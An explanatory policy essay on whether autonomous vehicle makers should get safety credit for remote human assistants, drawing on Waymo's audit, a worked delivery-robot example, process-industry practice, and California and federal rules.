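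Aurora's requirement also concerns the safety of the truck. A truck that pulls onto the shoulder and waits for hours might satisfy it while blocking an ambulance that needs the shoulder. The requirement is adequate only if "safety" includes the people a stopped truck could endanger, and if the truck can find a suitable place to stop on every road it uses. On a long bridge without a shoulder, Aurora might have to either keep its trucks off the bridge or take credit for a person who can get them moving.

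Even when it works as intended, a truck designed to be safe without human help will stop in some situations where a person could have told it to continue, and every stop carries a little risk. The designer might reduce the number of stops by letting the truck proceed with less certainty, which would be worse. It would be more accurate to claim no credit for staff preventing the worst outcomes, such as a collision at speed, and a measured amount for staff clearing stopped vehicles, than to claim no credit at all. The company would then have to measure what its staff do.

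### What did the best practice and the audit cover?

The main industry guidance is AVSC's best practice on remote assistance. Aurora led the writing of its definitions to separate remote assistance from remote control. Under the guidance, assistants must not perform safety-critical functions, and the automation alone decides how to carry out a suggestion safely. The guidance also covers how to train assistants and how to respond to an event that triggers a request.

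These rules help keep office staff from driving by accident, but they are a poor basis for credit. The guidance gives assistants no safety-critical function, so it need not address how reliably they would perform one. A company can follow it faithfully and still not know what share of dangerous failures its staff avert. If the company wants to claim no credit, following the guidance shows that its staff are not supposed to drive, but not what a car does when they give it a wrong answer.

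TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit confirmed that Waymo follows this guidance. Besides the line between assistance and remote driving, the auditors examined how Waymo trains its assistants and puts its procedures into practice. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also examined the company's cybersecurity. Waymo (2025) describes the audit as the first independent one that any autonomous driving company has completed of its remote assistance and safety case programmes.

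The second part of the audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed its policies for writing claims, finding evidence and running the whole process, and interviewed employees to check that they applied those policies consistently. According to Waymo, the auditors found that the programme follows AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and meets ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of structured argument. This is evidence of a disciplined process, which makes a false claim less likely but doesn't confirm that the cars are as safe as the evidence is supposed to show.

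Critics are less impressed by the audit. Koopman recommends the journalist Junko Yoshida's article "Behind Waymo's 'Independently Audited' Robotaxi Teleoperation". Yoshida challenges Waymo in the title by putting "Independently Audited" in quotation marks and by using the word "teleoperation", which Waymo rejects for its service. Koopman's objection that the industry's definitions do not address safety applies to the audit too.

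Neither of Waymo's accounts gives the figures needed to justify credit for a human fallback: how often cars fail to request help when they should, how long requests wait at the busiest times, how often assistants give wrong answers, and how often cars follow those answers. Within ten weeks of the announcement, requests overwhelmed the staff during the San Francisco power cut, and an assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer about the school bus. Neither event proves that the auditors made a mistake, since good training and procedures cannot prevent every error. But both happened at steps where a safety case would need a measured rate, and a finding that the company follows its procedures does not provide that rate.

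An auditor could measure some of these rates without waiting for an accident. Waymo logs every session and already scores its assistants for correctness. The auditor could draw a random sample of sessions, add more from the busiest hours, and ask qualified people who did not know the original answers to judge the same images. Comparing the answers with later footage from the car would catch mistakes that everyone made because the picture was poor. The auditor could then check what the car did after each wrong answer, and publish the number of errors with the number of questions.

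## Should the credit be capped or disallowed?

Until someone publishes those error rates, a regulator reading a safety case has to decide how far to trust the maker's claims about its remote staff. It could cap the credit at a fixed factor, however good the maker believes its staff to be. It could also refuse credit for particular hazards, such as an imminent collision, or refuse it altogether, so that the machine has to be safe enough without remote help. Or it could set no fixed limit and allow only as much credit as the maker's disclosed evidence supports.

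Companies and critics in the robotaxi debate have taken positions close to the last three of these. The fixed factor comes from chemical plants and refineries, and it does not appear in Koopman's recommendations, Senator Markey's, or the law California passed in 2026.

### Where does the factor of ten come from?

Engineers in the process industries have credited people in safety calculations for decades. In a *layer of protection analysis*, they list the independent safeguards that could interrupt one chain of events, such as a stuck valve that overfills a tank. They give each safeguard a probability of failing when the plant needs it. For an operator who responds to an alarm, the customary figure is 1 in 10, so crediting the operator cuts the estimated risk from that chain of events by a factor of ten. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these plants, also limits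 the credit for an ordinary control system to a factor of ten, which in practice limits the credit for an alarm that depends on it. To claim more, the plant generally has to build the alarm to the stricter requirements for safety systems.

The operator gets this credit only if the alarm works independently of whatever failed and the operator has a clear action to take and enough time to take it, usually many minutes. Analysts also assess each chain of events separately, so the operator gets no credit for a chain in which the level sensor sticks and no alarm sounds. The tenfold reduction in risk is reasonable only when applied this way, not to a whole fleet's risk at once.

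The factor's one attraction for robot makers is that they could test it. If a maker's staff handle 29 staged failures in a row without a miss, the maker can show with 95% confidence that they avert at least 90% of reported failures. Showing at least 99% takes roughly 300 in a row.

### Which hazards could a rule exclude?

Safety rules for factory machinery are a precedent for refusing the credit hazard by hazard. European law requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but only as a back-up to other protection. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, an emergency stop likewise cannot substitute for safeguarding. A guard on a metal press keeps hands out, while the emergency stop helps only after somebody has noticed a hand inside. The manufacturer must fit both, however well the emergency stop works.

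For robotaxis, the equivalent would be to refuse credit for remote staff when a car is about to hit someone. The industry has more or less conceded this, since its guidance keeps remote assistants away from safety-critical functions and Waymo says it does not use them to avoid collisions in real time.

It is harder to write a rule for situations that develop slowly but can still kill someone. Koopman lists what he considers life-and-death driving decisions that companies may leave to a remote assistant, including whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, when to enter the opposing lane to pass an obstruction, and whether to move a car after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. A rule that disallowed credit only for imminent collisions would still allow it for all of these decisions, but excluding every decision that could kill someone would leave very little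 credit for remote staff.

### Does Level 4 already rule out the credit?

SAE J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself but can request that a person take over, and that person has to be ready. At Level 4, the automation performs its own fallback within the conditions its designers chose, so if something fails, it has to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone taking over. A company that calls its robotaxi Level 4 is therefore claiming that the car can reach a safe stop without a person's help.

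Level 4 is a limited precedent for allowing no credit for human fallback, because it describes what designers intend the automation to do without setting how reliably it must do it. J3016 also allows remote assistants to advise a Level 4 car, so a car that stops safely whenever no assistant answers could still drive past a stopped school bus on an assistant's wrong advice.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays available, combines the two approaches. The car can first ask the driver to take over, normally with at least ten seconds' notice, but it must stop by itself if the driver does not respond. The regulation covers only fallback to someone in the driver's seat, not to remote staff.

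Among the companies, Aurora comes closest to a no-credit position, since it requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds. Koopman's liability proposal would go further in one respect, by requiring that either the computer or a qualified human driver always be fully in charge. If the computer is not good enough and remote driving is impractical, a safety driver would return to the vehicle. Makers could still claim credit for good advice, but the proposal would leave little room for a safety case that depends on an adviser who is never in charge.

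### What does each rule do to the delivery robots' figures?

The invented delivery fleet has 10 dangerous failures per million hours. The robots report 8 of them in time, and the staff avert 90% of those, which leaves 2.8. Wrong replies to harmless requests add 1 harmful event, so the real total is 3.8 per million hours.

A tenfold cap on the whole total would let the maker claim 10 ÷ 10 = 1. This is far better than the 0.1 claimed with a 99% rescue rate, but the real rate is still almost four times higher. The cap gives the staff credit for averting most of the 2 failures that nobody called them about in time, and those 2 alone cause twice the harm the maker claims.

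Suppose the cap applies only to failures that the robots hand over in time. The 8 then count as 0.8, and the claim is 2 + 0.8 = 2.8. Counting the wrong replies raises it to 3.8, which is the correct total. The match is exact only because the staff in this invented example avert 90% of the failures handed over in time. If they averted 60%, the real total would be 6.2, but the cap would still allow a claim of 3.8.

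The effect of excluding certain hazards from credit depends on how the regulator defines them. Suppose that 3 of the 8 reported failures leave a robot in the path of fast traffic, and that the regulator refuses credit for all 3. The claim becomes 2 + 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.5, even though the staff avert most of those 3. If the regulator instead refuses credit only where the danger develops faster than staff can reply, an honest maker's claim stays at 3.8, because it already counts such failures among the 2 that the staff cannot help with.

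If the regulator allows no credit, the figure is 10, the same as if the office had no staff. If the maker must also count the harm from the staff's wrong replies, the figure is 11. No real fleet would have staff who did only harm, but 11 is a safe upper limit for a regulator who trusts none of the maker's claims about rescues.

Under an evidence-based rule, the claim depends on test results. If the staff succeed in 90 of 100 realistic staged failures, a standard calculation supports a rescue rate of at least about 84%, with 95% confidence. The maker could then claim 4.3. More tests with the same success rate would bring the claim closer to 3.8.

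| Rule | Claimed harmful events per million hours (real figure: 3.8) |
|---|---|
| Tenfold cap on the total | 1 |
| Tenfold cap on failures reported in time, ignoring wrong replies | 2.8 |
| The same cap, counting wrong replies | 3.8 |
| Credit only as far as 100 staged tests support it, counting wrong replies | 4.3 |
| No credit for robots in fast traffic, counting wrong replies | 6.5 |
| No credit, as if the office were empty | 10 |
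| No credit, counting wrong replies | 11 |

Every row assumes that the maker knows how many failures go unreported, which will be the hardest number for it to measure. If a regulator accepted a guess of 0.5 instead of 2, most of the rules would be too lenient.

### What would a cap cost?

A cap can easily become the figure every company claims. If a regulator accepts a factor of ten without proof, it credits a company's staff with averting 90% of reported failures. A company whose staff avert only 60% then has no reason to measure the rate, because an honest test could only lower its credit.

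The maker should bear the burden of proof and claim the measured rate or the cap, whichever is lower. Process engineers are supposed to work this way, since they have to show that the operator has the alarm, the time and the instructions before they enter the customary figure for operator response.

A ceiling could also be unfair to a company with excellent staff, though in the delivery example the unfairness is small. Staff who averted 99% of reported failures would bring the real total down only to 3.08, and under the ceiling the maker would have to claim 3.8.

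The loss would be larger for a robot that reported every failure in time and never acted on a wrong reply. If staff prevented harm in 99% of failures, its 10 failures would cause 0.1 harmful events on average, but the maker could claim no fewer than 1. A regulator could let the maker exceed the ceiling if the maker produced the several hundred test results needed to support the 99% figure, much as a plant can earn more credit by building a better alarm.

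### What would a ban cost?

A ban on credit could discourage companies from training and employing good staff. The problem is worst if the maker has to count the staff's wrong replies but cannot count their rescues. It could then lower its claimed harm from 11 to 10 by closing the office, although the real harm would rise from 3.8 to 10.

Companies have other reasons to keep the remote office open, because a stuck vehicle earns nothing and holds up traffic. Aurora, for example, employs remote specialists without relying on them for safety. But a company that employs staff only to keep vehicles moving may reward quick answers over careful ones. Koopman describes a tired worker deciding whether a shape in a crosswalk is a shadow while a call-centre timer counts down to a reprimand.

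Machinery law requires an emergency stop button but does not allow it to replace a guard, so a safeguard can be compulsory without earning credit. A regulator could similarly require enough trained remote staff but ignore them when deciding whether the robot itself is safe enough.

A ban might also keep a useful service off the road. Suppose a city accepts up to 5 harmful events per million hours because human couriers cause about that many. The delivery fleet, at 3.8, would be safer than the couriers, but under a ban the city would judge it at 10 and reject it. Supporters of a ban can reply that rejection gives the maker a strong reason to improve the robot, including its ability to detect failures it now doesn't report.

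They can also point to the days when the office is unreachable. If that happened 1% of the time, the fleet's average harm would rise only from 3.8 to about 3.9. That small rise may not justify allowing the credit, because the 1% could fall on a single night in one city, when a storm or a power cut was also making the robots fail more often. The average would then be a poor measure of the risk to people in that city.

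Two limits would address both concerns. The city could allow at most 5 harmful events with the staff at work and at most, say, 8 with the office empty. The fleet would meet the first limit and fail the second, so the maker would have to improve the robot before it could operate. The maker would still benefit from good staff, because they would help the fleet meet the first limit. The second limit is a political choice, since it determines how much danger the city will tolerate when the office is empty.

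### What would an evidence rule cost?

Requiring evidence avoids arbitrary numbers, but someone has to pay for the tests and someone competent has to interpret them. The results also stop being valid when the software changes or when the company changes who answers requests for help. Koopman expects that economic pressure will eventually lead companies to let a chatbot handle these requests. A regulator could not use results from tests on trained people to judge the chatbot.

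Companies may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, as Waymo did when Markey asked how often its staff intervene. A regulator could receive the evidence in confidence, which would answer that objection, but the public would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation. Markey's office argues that the public deserves to know how often the vehicles rely on human guidance.

In a letter to the head of NHTSA, Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote that remote assistants may be an "important redundancy mechanism" but can introduce new risks without proper oversight. He does not want to abolish remote assistance, but his office wants companies to meet clear safety benchmarks for it before they expand further. That position is compatible with credit for human fallback, provided that someone sets the benchmarks and checks that companies meet them.

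### What do California's permit rules require?

California has come closest to an evidence rule. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and deploying autonomous vehicles, finalised new regulations on April 28, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech (2026). The regulations now require manufacturers to give the DMV a comprehensive description of their safety case.

According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the description has to explain how the manufacturer's evidence supports its case but need not include all of that evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV chose not to prescribe a standard, reasoning that no single one covers automated driving, but manufacturers have to state which standards and methods they used.

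This requirement gives officials something to question, and it goes further than the voluntary safety self-assessments that the federal government invites. But the DMV's explanation of it sets no limit on credit for remote staff. A manufacturer could apparently describe a 99% rescue rate and explain that staff tests support it, without submitting the tests. An official would have to know to ask whether the tests covered failures that the vehicle never reported.

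The DMV also changed what companies report about human help during testing. They used to report every disengagement, which is any time the autonomous mode switched off, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. Under the new rule they report only takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. Stakeholders had asked for the change to avoid reporting routine events, and the DMV agreed that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

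The new definition may leave out some serious events, although the old count did mix serious events with trivial ones. Uber's software in Tempe worked as its programmers had written it when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. If an attentive supervisor had braked in time, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned and that it had no takeover to report. Whether that argument would hold depends largely on how the DMV interprets "degradation". A narrow reading would increase uncounted credit, because the record would include the miles but not the rescue.

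California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced wider collision reporting and compulsory mileage data, which also help outsiders judge safety records. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. If requests for help were overwhelming a company's staff, the DMV could shrink the fleet without taking every vehicle off the road.

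### What did California's legislature change?

State senator Dave Cortese proposed much stricter rules for remote staff in his bill SB 1246. The March 2026 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times. Both remote drivers and remote assistants had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Companies had to report monthly how often remote staff or technicians on the scene took control, and state agencies had to publish the figures.

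Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The staffing ratio of one to three would have required about 1,000 for a fleet of that size. It would have made long queues less likely, but it would not have helped when a robot failed to request help or an assistant misread a picture.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that many provisions set arbitrary criteria instead of performance requirements. It also objected that the bill treated drivers and assistants alike despite their different tasks. Industry opponents criticized a requirement that a technician reach any incident within 10 minutes, because exits on parts of California's highways are more than 60 miles apart.

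Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily amended SB 1246 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), has no staffing ratio and no count of remote interventions, although GovBuddy's summary above the text still lists the ratio. The DMV will write guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, taking geography and traffic into account.

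The binding rules on location and licences now apply only to remote drivers, not assistants, although the legislature called in its findings for anyone "providing remote input" to be in the United States, to avoid long signal delays. This omission affects Waymo most. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas and holds local driving licences, and signals to those workers take 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for its American staff. The assistant in the Austin school bus incident was in Michigan, so the original location rule would not have prevented that mistake either.

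The law does require a manufacturer to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions predicted by its own planning and hazard analysis, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request for support. It defines remote assistants and drivers as natural persons, so a chatbot would not satisfy the staffing duty. The duty lapses when a wider telecommunications failure outside the manufacturer's control cuts off the vehicle. A backlog like the one in San Francisco would not excuse the manufacturer if the mobile network was still working.

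This resembles the emergency-stop approach because the law requires a human safeguard but does not specify how much credit it earns. For commercial vehicles without a steering wheel, pedals and a manual override, the law goes further and allows deployment only with remote staff who can put the vehicle in neutral, move it as an emergency official directs, or shut it down.

The law does not define "immediately," and its enforcement of the duty to respond is weaker than that of other parts. Cities and counties can seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send technicians or give notice of a fleetwide breakdown, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Neither penalty covers slow answers from remote assistants. The main sanction for those is that the DMV cannot renew or expand a permit unless the manufacturer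 certifies compliance, and that rule exempts heavy trucks.

A separate rule, in force since July 2026, gives emergency officials a phone line that a human operator must answer within 30 seconds. The bill's supporters say some emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes during the San Francisco power cut.

From 2028 the DMV will publish quarterly statistics for each manufacturer, based on records of technicians' response times, immobilised vehicles, crashes and requests from emergency officials. These should show how often a fleet's vehicles get stuck and how long they take to clear, which helps in estimating the harm when nobody answers. They will not show how often a remote worker prevented a problem, because they lack the monthly count from the March version.

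### What has the federal government done?

On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications and for signal delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. He does not appear to have introduced it by early November. NHTSA's November inquiry into Waymo's school bus recall may examine some remote assistants' answers, but it is much narrower than the investigation Markey requested.

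Of the subjects on Markey's list, reporting would do the most to expose inflated safety claims. A limit on signal delay would be hard to justify with current evidence. Markey's report acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes remote *assistance* dangerous, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites comes from research on remote driving.

Markey had already introduced a different bill, the AV Safety Data Act, on January 29. It would require companies to report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Outsiders could use the mileage to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. The stoppage data would show some of the harm that crash rates miss, but Markey's announcement did not mention a count of human interventions.

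Federal transport officials have so far published plans but no binding rules. The Department of Transportation released a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026, which creates no new obligations, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), written by the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, the department promises an advance notice of a rule on performance standards for automated driving, an early step at which it invites comments before drafting anything. The department could then settle whether a vehicle has to meet the standard with its remote staff, without them, or both.

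In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, which can happen when the vehicles get stuck. It warned that it would use its enforcement powers. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how the vehicles support emergency crews. Holland & Knight considers the bill unlikely to progress in this Congress.

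Congress could also undo California's rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would create a national framework, and the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April expressly overrode all state and local laws on autonomous vehicles. The committee called the bill's passage speculative. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) reports that a January draft would have set up a national repository for crash reports and quarterly mileage, and barred state agencies from demanding crash reports that the repository already covered. If a similar bill passed with the override, California could lose its safety-case requirement, and could lose its staffing duties before they took effect.
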